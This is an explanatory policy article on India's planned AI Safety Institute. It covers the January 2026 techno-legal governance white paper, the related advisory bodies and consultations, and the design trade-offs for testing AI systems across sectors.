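# The AI Safety Institute in India's January 2026 White Paper on Techno-Legal AI Governance

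## The white paper and the bodies it describes

The Indian government wants to use the AI Safety Institute to test artificial intelligence systems and study the harm they can do. On 23 January 2026, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser released a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, which proposes four bodies for governing AI in India and makes the institute the main centre for testing AI systems across sectors. The government had already announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025.

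The Principal Scientific Adviser is the Indian government's chief adviser on science. Ajay Kumar Sood held the post when the white paper appeared. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser is under the Cabinet Secretariat, and its role is to advise and coordinate. For example, its order *Constitution of an Empowered Technology Group* (2020) announced a group to coordinate policy on technologies that need heavy spending. The office has no regulatory powers, so it cannot license an AI system, fine the company that made it or order anyone to submit to a test.

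The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for AI policy. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. About 44% of the money is for computing capacity, based on figures in a later white paper by Jain and Thakur, two policy staff in Sood's office. The Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" strand had 13 projects under way by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

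Several countries have AI safety institutes. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, defines them as organisations that test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. To find out whether a chatbot gives women worse loan advice than men, for example, a tester needs a set of questions, a rule for scoring the answers and some reason to believe that the score predicts what will happen in a real bank. Often somebody has to work these out before testing can start. The definition does not include any power over the companies whose systems an institute tests. In that respect an institute is closer to a laboratory than to a regulator, and somebody else has to act on its findings.

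### The techno-legal approach

Sood's office begins by criticising ordinary regulation. Because AI systems adapt, spread quickly and cross borders, "command-and-control" laws are not enough to deal with privacy breaches, bias, deepfakes and other harms, according to the Independent Directors Databank's summary (2026). DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports the white paper's blunter warning that India's ability to govern AI is fragmented and reactive, and that deployment will probably keep outpacing safeguards until new mechanisms work at scale.

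As a remedy, the office proposes the techno-legal approach, in which developers build legal duties into AI systems as technical controls while the authorities continue to enforce the law from outside. IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* (2026) gives the official definition of the approach as a practical model that makes governance part of how developers design and run AI systems "by default". Sood had already used the term in his message at the front of the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) (the "2025 Guidelines"), which MeitY published in November 2025.

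Data protection is the easiest example. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, a company may process personal data only with the person's consent or for certain legitimate uses. Bahukhandi (2026) explains in *AI Regulation In India* that consent must be free, specific and informed, and that it covers only the stated purpose and the data necessary for it. Suppose a bank wants to train a model on its old loan applications. If the law is enforced only from outside the system, the bank trains the model, an applicant complains or an auditor notices, and the Data Protection Board may then impose a penalty. By then the data have already shaped the model, and their influence is difficult to remove.

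With a techno-legal control, every application carries a machine-readable record of what the applicant agreed to. Before training starts, software compares this record with the bank's declared purpose. It removes applications from people who agreed only to "assessment of this loan", keeps those from people who agreed to "improvement of credit models", and logs each decision for auditors.

Such a check covers only part of what the Act requires. Software can match two labels, but a person has to decide whether "improving our services" covers the training of a credit model, and whether the model really needs every field on the form. The bank might also declare a false purpose. Somebody outside the bank therefore has to test whether the control works as the bank believes, so a testing institute belongs in a white paper about building law into software.

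India already has one binding rule of this type. Since 20 February 2026, amended rules under the Information Technology Act have required online services that let people create synthetic audio or video to label the material and embed permanent metadata that makes it traceable. Bahukhandi counts this as an advance for the techno-legal approach. The white paper relies on voluntary commitments for much else. According to a report by the news agency ANI, carried by Public TV (2026), these include transparency reports and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave), and the government plans financial, technical and regulatory incentives for organisations that do well. A developer with no specific legal duty to include a control could presumably forgo the incentives and leave it out.

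The white paper applies these controls at five stages in the life of an AI system, which the law firm AMLEGALS lists in AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*:

- **Data collection.** The concern here is what goes into the system and with whose permission. The bank's consent check would do its work on material gathered at this point.
- **Data protection.** The developer has to keep personal information safe once it is in hand.
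- **Model training.** The white paper promotes differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can work out a single person's record from the result, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted throughout.
- **Inference.** This is the running of a trained model to produce answers. "AI firewalls", which appear among the white paper's controls in DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026), would fit here, as filters on what goes into a model and what comes out.
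- **Agents.** These are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, by making a payment for instance, where a chatbot would only answer.

Developers are to put the controls in through their own "techno-legal teams", and the institute is to examine the systems from outside. None of the five stages is specifically for testing.

The AMLEGALS summary also includes a distinction between AI users and AI subjects that matters for testing. If a clerk screens welfare claims with an AI system, the clerk is the user and the claimant, who may never see the system, is the subject. A test that checks only whether the clerk gets quick and useful answers will miss claimants whom the system wrongly turns down. Testers would also need to consider the summary's admission that privacy safeguards can make a model less useful or less inclusive. For example, noise added to hide individuals' data can also obscure the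 patterns of a small language community, so that the model serves that community badly.

### The four bodies

Sood's office wants an AI Governance Group at the top, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. The group would coordinate ministries, regulators and policy advisory bodies to end what the white paper, as quoted by ANI, calls "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes". It would also set uniform standards, look for gaps in regulation and recommend changes to the law.

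A Technology and Policy Expert Committee, housed in MeitY, would advise the group. Its members would come from law, public policy, machine learning, AI safety and cybersecurity, and would keep the group informed of new AI capabilities and of policy abroad.

The institute's main job, as Public TV reported it, is "evaluating, testing, and ensuring the safety of AI systems" used in any sector. It would also develop technical tools for the IndiaAI Mission and write risk reports and compliance reviews for policymakers.

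Finally, the white paper describes a national database of AI incidents, which would cover safety failures, biased outcomes and security breaches. Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society organisations would submit reports. The database would follow the model of the OECD's AI incident monitor, with changes to suit Indian sectors and institutions.

If a hospital found that a diagnostic system kept missing a disease in one patient population, it would report this to the incident database. The institute would then test the system and write a risk report. The expert committee would explain the finding to the group, which would recommend a change in the rules. No one's legal position would change until Parliament, a ministry or a sector regulator (a body with legal powers over one industry, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking) made that change.

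The body at the top of this structure now exists, though in a different form. An order of 13 April 2026, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), made the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, its chair and a junior minister its vice chair. The Principal Scientific Adviser is one of eight other members. The rest are the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and MeitY itself. The group also has economic work. It is to assess how AI will affect jobs and to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

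Replacing a scientific adviser with a minister as chair has some merit, since a minister can direct a ministry and its budget, while an adviser can only persuade. The membership is harder to defend, because the order requires the group to coordinate policy across sector regulators but gives none of them a seat. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, an April 2026 column, Nadkarni lists the Reserve Bank, the securities and telecoms regulators, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board among those missing. These are the bodies that could impose obligations in response to a bad test result.

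A second order of the same date, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), set up the six-seat expert committee. MeitY's secretary, its most senior civil servant, chairs it. Two members are academics, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry bodies: NASSCOM for software companies, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT for hardware manufacturers. The order reserves no seat for civil society or for a lawyer, although the white paper called for legal expertise. The secretary is also the convener of the group that the committee advises, so advice that is awkward for MeitY has to go through MeitY to reach that group.

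Neither order mentions the institute or the incident database. The group's duty to study emerging risks and gaps in regulation is the closest they come to providing a channel for the institute's reports.

Official and press descriptions of the institute do not agree. A February 2026 backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) listed it as a new institution beside the group and the committee, two months before the orders that created those two. In August, Nadkarni (2026) wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the government had established the IndiaAI Safety Institute. In October, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told an industry conference that the Mission meant to add safety projects following the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard. That phrase could refer to a future event at least as easily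 as to a past one.

### Legal standing

The white paper is the second in a series called "Emerging Policy Priorities for India's AI Ecosystem". The first, from December 2025, was about access to computing power and data. The third, *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models*, followed in March 2026. In it, Jain and Thakur write that all the papers in the series are "solely" explanatory and that readers should not take the views in them as formal policy positions of the office. The official statement at the January release used the milder phrase "explanatory knowledge documents", as quoted by IANS. Bahukhandi treats all three papers as non-binding.

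The white paper creates no body and puts no duty on anyone. The national database that ANI reports "will be established" is a proposal from advisers. By comparison, each of the April orders is a two-page memorandum with a list of members, terms of reference, the minister's approval and a deputy secretary's signature. A document of that kind would be better evidence that the institute exists in law than a policy paper that mentions it.

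Sood's office prefers to rely on India's existing laws. Bansal (2026), in *Why India’s Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*, describes a scheme of technical controls based on existing statutes and regulations. The Independent Directors Databank lists the scheme's parts: general laws such as the Information Technology Act, the criminal code and the data protection act; sector rules from the Reserve Bank, the securities regulator and the medical research council; and voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. This was government policy at the time. The 2025 Guidelines advise that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" on the current assessment of risks, and ministers told Parliament much the same in December 2025.

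In July 2026 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, announced that the ministry would begin drafting AI regulation. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month while still asking for "a techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warrant a law, reversing the December position, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper did not appear within the month, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation that advanced AI models had moved on. A law could give the institute a statutory footing and a right to demand access to AI systems, which a white paper cannot. For now the institute's builders have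 to work with existing statutes and whatever help the sector regulators choose to give.

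## What the white paper asks the institute to do

The fullest press account of the institute's mandate is a three-sentence summary by ANI, carried by Public TV and Lokmat Times. The institute's first duty is "evaluating, testing, and ensuring the safety" of AI systems that are "deployed across sectors", and it is to be the country's "primary centre" for this work. It is also to support the IndiaAI Mission with tools for content authentication, bias and cybersecurity, write risk reports and compliance reviews that inform policy decisions, and work with safety institutes and standards bodies abroad. An article by the news site Inc42, which Askwiki reposted as *Top Scientific Advisor Urges Govt To Build A National AI Risk Registry* (2026), also lists training.

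Other accounts word the main duty differently from ANI. AMLEGALS, in its list of insights, uses "evaluating, testing, and researching" and omits "ensuring". Inc42 writes that the institute would evaluate "high-risk systems", a much smaller class than all systems in use across sectors. A bank's spam filter, for example, falls within ANI's wording but probably not Inc42's. ANI's version is the most likely to be exact, because ANI puts the phrase in quotation marks and the other two summarise. Even so, it would be risky to design the whole institute around the word "ensuring".

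The table divides the institute's mandate into tasks. The duties come from Sood's office, while the inputs, activities and checks are inferences from what such work normally involves.

| Duty | What the institute needs | What it does | What it produces, and for whom | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate and test AI systems | Access to the system, test questions, a scoring rule | Runs the tests and judges what the scores mean for the system's use | A test result; recipient unknown | A dated report gives the system, version, method and scores |
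| Ensure that systems are safe | A test result, and power to act on it | Gets an unsafe system fixed, restricted or withdrawn | A safer system, for the people it affects | A record of the change and a repeat test |
| Build tools for content authentication, bias and cybersecurity | Sample media, data on different groups, known attacks | Writes software and measures its errors | Working tools, for the IndiaAI Mission and presumably developers | Anyone can obtain the tool, its error rates and a list of users |
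| Write risk reports | Test results, incident records, outside research | Estimates how likely and how serious a harm is | A report for policymakers | A published report, and a later decision that cites it |
| Write compliance reviews | A rule, and evidence of what the system does | Compares the two | Findings for policymakers | The review quotes the rule and gives a finding on each part |
| Work with foreign institutes and standards bodies | Staff time, and test material worth sharing | Runs joint tests and drafts standards | Joint results and draft text, for those bodies | A joint publication or a proposal in the institute's name |
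| Train people (in Inc42's account only) | Teachers and course material | Runs courses | Trained staff; recipients unknown | Course records, and trainees who go on to run tests |

### Evaluating, testing and ensuring

Suppose a state government uses face-matching software to confirm the identity of people claiming a pension. The institute tests the software by running photographs of known people through it and counting the mistakes. It finds that the software wrongly rejects 6 in 100 elderly women and 1 in 100 elderly men.

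To evaluate the software, somebody then has to decide whether 6 in 100 is tolerable, which depends on what happens after a rejection. A woman loses an hour if she can show her card to a clerk the same day, but if her payments stop, she may be unable to buy food. The institute would therefore need people who understand pensions as well as people who understand error rates. It would not need authority over the state government, provided that government gave it access.

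Ensuring safety is harder, because the institute would have to change what happens to the claimants. If the state government declines to bring back the manual check, a body with only expertise can only write a second report. Somebody with authority has to order the repair or suspend the software. Parliament could give the institute that authority by statute, or the institute could rely on a body that already has it, such as a sector regulator or a government department buying software. In a longer analysis, AMLEGALS expects the white paper to influence public procurement standards. A department could require suppliers to pass the institute's tests as a condition of its tenders. That would probably be the quickest way to give a test result some force, but it would cover only systems the government buys.

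Even a powerful institute could not ensure safety in the strict sense, because a system that passes its tests may still fail in a situation that nobody tested. A more realistic duty, and one that an outsider could check, would be to bring particular risks below an agreed level, for example a wrongful rejection rate of under 1 in 100 for every large group of claimants.

Foreign governments have been more cautious with their wording. techUK (2024) reported that evaluations by the United Kingdom's new institute would give companies data about the risks but would not be a "red or green light" on release. Companies would make that decision themselves. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a report on the first group of AI safety institutes, describes them as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. An Indian institute that could "ensure" safety would be a different type of organisation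 from the ones it is supposed to work with.

An expert body without power can still leave a public record of its work. In spring 2026 the British institute, now known as UK AISI, published an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model was the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations. Readers can see which model the institute examined, on what kind of task and with what result. If the Indian institute published the same three facts about any one system, that would be good evidence that it had begun its main job.

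### Systems already in use

The word "deployed" suggests that the institute would test systems after their release. Testing before release can find problems before they harm anyone, but usually only the developer has the model then, so the institute would need the developer's consent or a legal right of access.

After release, testers need to assess the whole system in which the model is used. For the pension software, that includes the model, the threshold for accepting a match, the cameras in district offices and the clerks who deal with rejections. Two states could get very different results from the same model because one has better cameras. Testers can also use complaints and incident reports, which do not exist before release. But by then some claimants may already have lost money, and the supplier may replace the model a month after the test. Each result would need a version number,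 a date and a rule for when to test again.

"Deployed across sectors" might only mean that the institute's work covers every industry, without specifying when testing happens. This broader reading has some support. AMLEGALS describes a graded scheme in which high-risk systems face assessment and stress tests before deployment, then audits and incident reporting once in use. Inc42 likewise lists controls for the whole life of a system, from data collection to "kill switches" that stop an AI agent. Neither names the institute as the body that would carry out the earlier checks, which developers or private auditors might do instead. The people setting up the institute will have to ask whether its job includes those checks, because testing before release requires agreements with developers, while testing in use requires agreements with banks, hospitals and government departments.

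### Tools, reviews and work abroad

For content authentication, Sood's office favours provenance, a record of where a picture, video or sound clip came from. According to Inc42, it would require disclosure, persistent identifiers and cryptographic metadata from the moment content is generated. In a typical scheme, the software that makes a picture computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. A checking tool later recomputes the fingerprint, and a mismatch shows that the file has been altered. But a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, so the tool has nothing to check. The institute would therefore have to publish how often its tool fails on copied and compressed files as well as on clean ones.

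A tool for bias could also support "impact-aware" data withdrawal, a proposal described by AMLEGALS. Under it, a person's request to erase data from an AI system would lead to a fairness assessment before any deletion. The worry is that if many people from a small community withdraw their data, the model may become less accurate for those who remain. The tool would have to estimate the model's accuracy for that community with and without the data. Someone would then have to decide whether the estimated loss of accuracy justifies keeping data that a person wants erased. AMLEGALS counts this among the more controversial proposals, with good reason, since it sets one person's right against the interests of a group.

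Building tools could also compromise the institute's testing. If a hospital adopts the institute's bias checker and the institute later examines the hospital's system, the institute is partly evaluating its own tool. Using a separate team for testing, or an outside laboratory for those cases, would reduce the problem.

The institute can write a risk report without any law behind it, but a compliance review needs a rule. The binding rule on labelling synthetic media is clear enough for such a review. A reviewer could generate 200 clips on a service, check each for the label and the embedded metadata, and report, for example, that 14 lacked one or the other.

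Most of the other material is less suitable. According to Independent Directors Databank, the existing framework mixes statutes and sector regulations with voluntary standards. A company can fall short of a voluntary standard without breaking any law. Compliance with a general duty of fairness is also hard to review until someone decides which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large. The Government of India's February 2026 backgrounder acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it is unclear how liability divides among developers, deployers and users. So a reviewer might show that the pension software treats women worse and still be unable to say who is in breach.

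The institute might get some of its evidence from the companies. Inc42 reports proposals for logs, attestations and audit trails, and AMLEGALS describes standard information sheets giving a model's intended use, training data, performance limits and bias risks. A reviewer could start by checking the sheet's claims, which the company would then have to defend. This would take less work than examining a system from scratch.

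According to ANI, these reviews would inform "policy decisions". That wording suggests they are meant for officials who want to know how well a rule is working, and a typical review might cover twenty banks without judging any of them. If the institute is to review individual companies, someone will have to tell both the institute and the companies.

The duty to work with other countries is the easiest to fulfil on paper, since a signed agreement or a seat at a meeting would count. A joint test would be better evidence of cooperation, because the institute would need its own staff and methods to take part. It would also need something to offer its partners, and the obvious candidate is test material for Indian conditions. Sood's office finds that Western benchmarks do not reflect local languages, accents and skin tones, according to Inc42. At the October 2026 conference where the IndiaAI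 Mission's Sudeep Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", Business Standard reported. The United States and China had recently agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava wanted India to have a part in international talks on AI safety rules, and test results that other countries cannot produce would help its case.

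### What the mandate leaves open

ANI, Inc42 and AMLEGALS give no full answer to seven questions that the institute's builders would have to settle.

- Legal powers: unknown. None of the three accounts mentions a right for the institute to demand access to a model, order a system's withdrawal or impose a fine.
- Budget: unknown. The February backgrounder recommends "adequate resources" for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, without a figure.
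- Staff: unknown, both in number and in kind. The duties call for machine-learning engineers, security testers, lawyers and people with experience of particular sectors.
- Deadlines: unknown. There is no date for the first test or the first report.
- Systems that must undergo testing: partly known. AMLEGALS defines high-risk systems as those that could affect life, liberty, health or access to justice. A model that scores loan applications is not obviously on that list. Who would classify systems, and whether the institute's tests would be compulsory for any of them, is unknown.
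- Publication: unknown. Policymakers would receive the reports, but the public might not. If everything stays confidential, an outsider could not distinguish an institute that works quietly from one that does nothing.
- Duty to act on results: unknown. Nobody appears to have an obligation even to reply.

The government could easily narrow the last gap by requiring any public body that receives a finding to reply in writing within, say, 60 days and explain what it will do. The institute would not need power over AI systems for this, and the replies would show whether anyone used its work.

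Inc42 reports that the incident database would support "data-driven audits and targeted regulatory interventions", but it is unclear whether the institute would run the database, carry out the audits or only read the entries. If the institute had no access to the entries, it would have to choose its tests without knowing which systems had already gone wrong.

### Adviser or gatekeeper

One fair reading is that the institute would be a technical adviser that tests systems, explains the results and leaves decisions to others. Most of the wording supports this. Evaluating and testing are technical work, and the reports are to "inform" policy. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's page *Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute as "for testing", within an approach it calls "light-touch". Sood's foreword to the Government of India's 2025 Guidelines gives the institute "technical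 validation & safety research" and leaves strategic oversight to the group and the expert committee. The white paper's preference for voluntary commitments, and its advice against a separate AI law for now, also fit an advisory role.

On the other reading, the institute would become a de facto gatekeeper whose approval developers need in practice, even though no statute requires it. The word "ensuring" is the strongest support for this, followed by the institute's position as "primary centre", which leaves little room for a competing opinion. Compliance reviews suggest that the institute would judge who has followed the rules. Inc42 also reports proposals for mandatory disclosures and compulsory audits. These need not contradict the advice against an AI law, because Sood's office wants to fill gaps through sector guidelines and targeted amendments. For example, the central bank could make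 an audit compulsory for lenders. But the accounts do not name the institute as the auditor, so the compulsory measures support the gatekeeper reading only if the institute is given that job.

The current text better supports reading the institute's role as that of an adviser. The word "ensuring" is not enough to establish a power that appears nowhere else in the mandate, especially since the publisher calls the white paper explanatory.

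A new law may change this. On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw said that India needed a fresh AI-specific law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reports that in October the government described its coming consultation paper as the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework. Vaishnaw also wanted industry to play a key role in regulation, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). That could mean that companies assess themselves and the institute checks a sample, or something looser. The consultation paper has been delayed, so the institute's part in any new law is unknown.

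The institute could also become a gatekeeper without a new law. If several state health departments started asking for an institute report before buying diagnostic software, a company that waited nine months for a test would lose those contracts. It would have nobody to appeal to, because officially the institute would only have given advice. The people setting up the institute could guard against this by publishing the test criteria and waiting times, and by letting companies respond to bad results before a report is published.

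## Setting up the institute: the plans of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, before the government had decided to set up an Indian AI safety institute, people were arguing about whether it should advise or control. Britain set up the first such institute in November 2023 with an initial £100 million, and the United States and Japan soon followed, according to OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to start an international network of institutes. India attended the summit but was not one of the ten.

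### The debate of autumn 2024

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024) found opinion in India divided over setting up an institute. Chaudhuri, who then ran the think tank Carnegie India, had talked to people in government, industry and civil society. Supporters thought an institute could give poorer countries a say in global safety norms and supply testing skills that the government might lack. Doubters feared another bureaucracy in a field where several ministries already had views on regulation. Some suspected that India was considering an institute only because Western governments wanted one.

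Chaudhuri proposed building something unlike the foreign institutes, and perhaps not calling it an institute. It could be based at a leading technical university or an incubator for social projects. It would offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on agriculture, water or health, including visitors from countries such as Kenya. Ministries would continue to make the rules. This might have reassured the companies, but the plan is mostly about helping people build AI systems. Chaudhuri does not explain who would test those systems, or how the testers would stay independent of builders in the same laboratory.

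MeitY held its consultation on 7 October 2024. Abhishek Singh, the ministry official who also headed the IndiaAI Mission, chaired it. The ministry consulted Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, along with industry bodies, several IITs, consultancies and civil society groups. Officials told them that the institute would help to set standards and guidelines but would not act as a regulator, according to OdishaBytes, which cited a Hindustan Times report. The ministry had apparently decided on the institute's powers before the consultation.

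The questions it sent out beforehand fit that impression. They covered the institute's objectives, structure and partners, how it could develop safety tools suited to India, and how it could win support at home and abroad. None covered what access the institute would need to companies' systems or how much it should cost.

One reply, Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), went much further than the ministry had in mind. The foundation, a Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, wanted at least 20% of the institute's governing structure to come from civil society, and the labour, health and education ministries to be represented in its leadership. Under its proposal, every AI project would have its own safety committee with one outside member, and nobody could deploy a tool until the committee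 had cleared it. The institute would keep a list of qualified outsiders. This would have amounted to a licensing system, and none of the official plans of 2025 adopted it.

In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) proposed a design closer to the one the government eventually chose. Sahiba, who works at The Dialogue, a think tank that took part in the consultation, compared three foreign institutes. Britain had built its institute like a start-up inside government. The United States had placed its institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and formed a supporting consortium of more than 280 organisations. Singapore had given the job to an existing research centre. For India, Sahiba recommended an advisory body with a central office and many partners, focused on AI as used by hospitals, banks and logistics firms. She also wanted it to be well funded and to employ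 leading researchers.

The law firm Ikigai Law brought together more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. They agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers, unlike the European Union's AI Office, according to Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025). The firm advises technology companies, so its choice of participants may have contributed to this agreement. Participants agreed less about the institute's structure. Several favoured a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office assigns work to universities, companies and other partners. Others discussed a consortium, whose members would contribute expertise and govern together, or a more decentralised arrangement. Participants expected data, computing power and skilled people to be scarce.

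One participant compared testing an AI system to assessing a new employee, whose manager keeps reviewing their work after the first week. The comparison is useful for planning the institute's budget because repeated reviews add to the workload each year. An institute that tests 20 new systems a year and rechecks each of them annually would run 20 tests in its first year and 60 in its third.

### The question in Parliament

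On 20 December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha (the upper house of Parliament), asked whether the government envisaged the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator" and whether it had decided how to select the institute's members.

Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, gave one written answer to all of this in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He described India's place in international AI rankings, the plan for 10,000 AI chips, student fellowships, an innovation challenge with 900 applications, and eight research projects on responsible AI. He attached a list of 27 places that would get data laboratories. He discussed the institute only in the final paragraph, where he told O'Brien that the government had consulted a diverse group about its "framework, scope, and operational model" and that the institute was to be a key pillar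 of AI governance.

Prasada did not use the word "advisor" or "regulator", and he gave no procedure for choosing members. Officials had told companies in October that the institute would not regulate, so he could have said in a sentence which role it would have. Ministers may have wanted to keep their options open, or an official may simply have reused the ministry's standard text about the Mission. CeRAI's *Indian MPs are also curious about AI* estimates that MPs asked 80 to 100 questions about AI that session, which would have given officials good reason to reuse text. O'Brien's question was a type that receives only a written reply, so he could not press the minister in the chamber.

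The question about advisers was partly answered in 2025, but that year's plans still had no procedure for choosing the institute's members. Whoever sets up the institute has to decide who appoints its head, how long the head serves, and who can dismiss the head after an unwelcome report.

### The announcement of January 2025

Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. MeitY's press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), consists largely of price tables for renting AI chips and gives the institute one paragraph. The Mission would "incubate" the institute as part of its Safe and Trusted AI pillar, and universities and companies would join the hub and take up projects under that pillar. The institute's research would use Indian datasets and suit India's social, cultural and linguistic diversity.

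Vaishnaw also announced that the institute would adopt a techno-legal approach, according to an account on the website of the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The idea of connecting the two therefore predates the white paper by almost a year.

The paragraph gives no budget, staff number or opening date, and does not name a head or mention testing AI systems. The closest item to testing in the press release is a call for research proposals, whose five themes include "stress testing tools".

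IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation under MeitY, runs the Mission. Incubating a new unit there is practical because the unit can use the existing payroll, contracts and purchasing rules, and nobody has to wait for Parliament to pass a law.

The disadvantage is a conflict of interest. At the same event Vaishnaw invited companies to propose Indian foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), which the Mission would support with grants, computing credits and equity investments. By August 2025 the Mission was supporting four start-ups, with 60% of the funding as equity, according to the Government of India's 2025 Guidelines. If the IndiaAI Safety Institute found that one of these companies' models gave dangerous medical advice in Tamil, its report would embarrass the programme that pays its staff and could reduce the value of that programme's public investment.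 Letting the institute's head publish test results without the Mission's approval could reduce this risk. So could an end date for the incubation, which the announcement did not include.

### How the partners would work

On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI invited universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies to become partners. The call gave the IndiaAI Safety Institute a four-part mandate: research on tools, benchmarks and measurement; frameworks and guidelines for India; training; and preparation for the next generation of AI systems. Each partner would set up a "Cell" to do the work the hub assigned it.

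Kumar reports in *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* that each cell needed a head with more than ten years' experience in AI and at least three technical staff, with one person stationed at MeitY in New Delhi. The partner had to cover at least half of the project's cost from its own resources and could not spend IndiaAI's money on hardware. The work could include testing and benchmarking AI systems, red-teaming, legal research and raising public awareness.

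According to fundsforNGOs, the hub would divide the work based on each partner's expertise, the support it had offered, its detailed proposals, the make-up of its cell and the institute's own work plan. Only the work plan starts from what India needs, while the other criteria depend on what partners can do or want to do. If ten universities offer research on bias and none offers to test AI agents, the hub has to recruit someone else, test the agents itself or leave that work undone.

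The hub may have been little more than the Mission's own office. In October 2025 Singh told a conference that the IndiaAI Safety Institute had a hub-and-spoke model in which "the hub remains India AI vision", according to The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025). "Vision" is probably a mishearing of "Mission" or "division", and either word would mean that the hub was the organisation already running the Mission.

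### Hub and spoke or a central laboratory

The main alternative was a central laboratory with its own researchers, computers and secure rooms. The two designs differ in speed, cost, secrecy, skill and accountability, and neither is better on all five.

The hub-and-spoke network was slow to start, although it should be quicker to set up than a single laboratory because IITs and companies already employ people who can test AI systems. IndiaAI extended the deadline for partners from 9 June to 9 July 2025, more than five months after the announcement, and still had to choose among the applicants and assign work. A running network can carry out many slow projects at once but may respond slowly in an emergency. If a hospital reported that its triage software was sending heart patients home, a single laboratory could start work the same day, but a hub would first have to find a suitable cell with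 free staff and agree terms, unless it already had a standing contract for urgent tests.

The network costs the government much less than Britain's initial £100 million, which was about 1,100 crore rupees, or more than a tenth of the whole five-year IndiaAI Mission budget. In India, partners pay half the cost and use equipment they already have or can rent. Renting is cheap. At the lowest price bid in January 2025, 100 hours on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips cost 136,000 rupees, or as little as 81,600 after the Mission's subsidy of up to 40%. Salaries would cost more, and a state university may find it harder than a software company to pay its half. The cost-sharing rule could therefore favour companies, some of which sell AI systems themselves.

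Secrecy is harder to maintain across fifteen cells than in one laboratory. A developer that lends out an unreleased model wants to know exactly who can use it, and a bank that hands over its loan records wants the same assurance. A single laboratory needs only one agreement and one secure building, while fifteen cells have fifteen sets of staff, one of which may work for a competitor. The developer would probably either refuse to lend the model or offer a restricted version that reveals less. Findings about security flaws are also sensitive, because an attacker could use them before the developer has repaired the system.

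The network is better placed than a central office to supply some skills. To test a health chatbot in Assamese, Santali and Malayalam, the institute needs native speakers and doctors as well as engineers, and no single office in Delhi is likely to employ them all. But the hub needs staff who can recognise a bad test. If a cell reports that the chatbot is 96% accurate, they should ask who wrote the questions, whether the model had already seen them in training, and how many of the errors could have killed someone. Ten partners, each with the minimum cell, would bring at least 30 technical staff, ten of whom might sit at MeitY. Those ten would presumably remain employees of their universities and companies, and would take their experience back with them.

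Accountability is the weakest part of the hub-and-spoke model. Suppose a cell tests a scanning tool and passes it, and the tool then misses tuberculosis in hundreds of patients. The hospital blames the institute, the institute blames the cell, and the cell says it used the test the institute had approved. The Right to Information Act also lets citizens demand documents from public bodies, but it generally does not cover private companies directly. The institute could address much of this by signing every result itself, naming the cell that did the work, publishing the cell's financial interests and having a second cell repeat a sample of tests.

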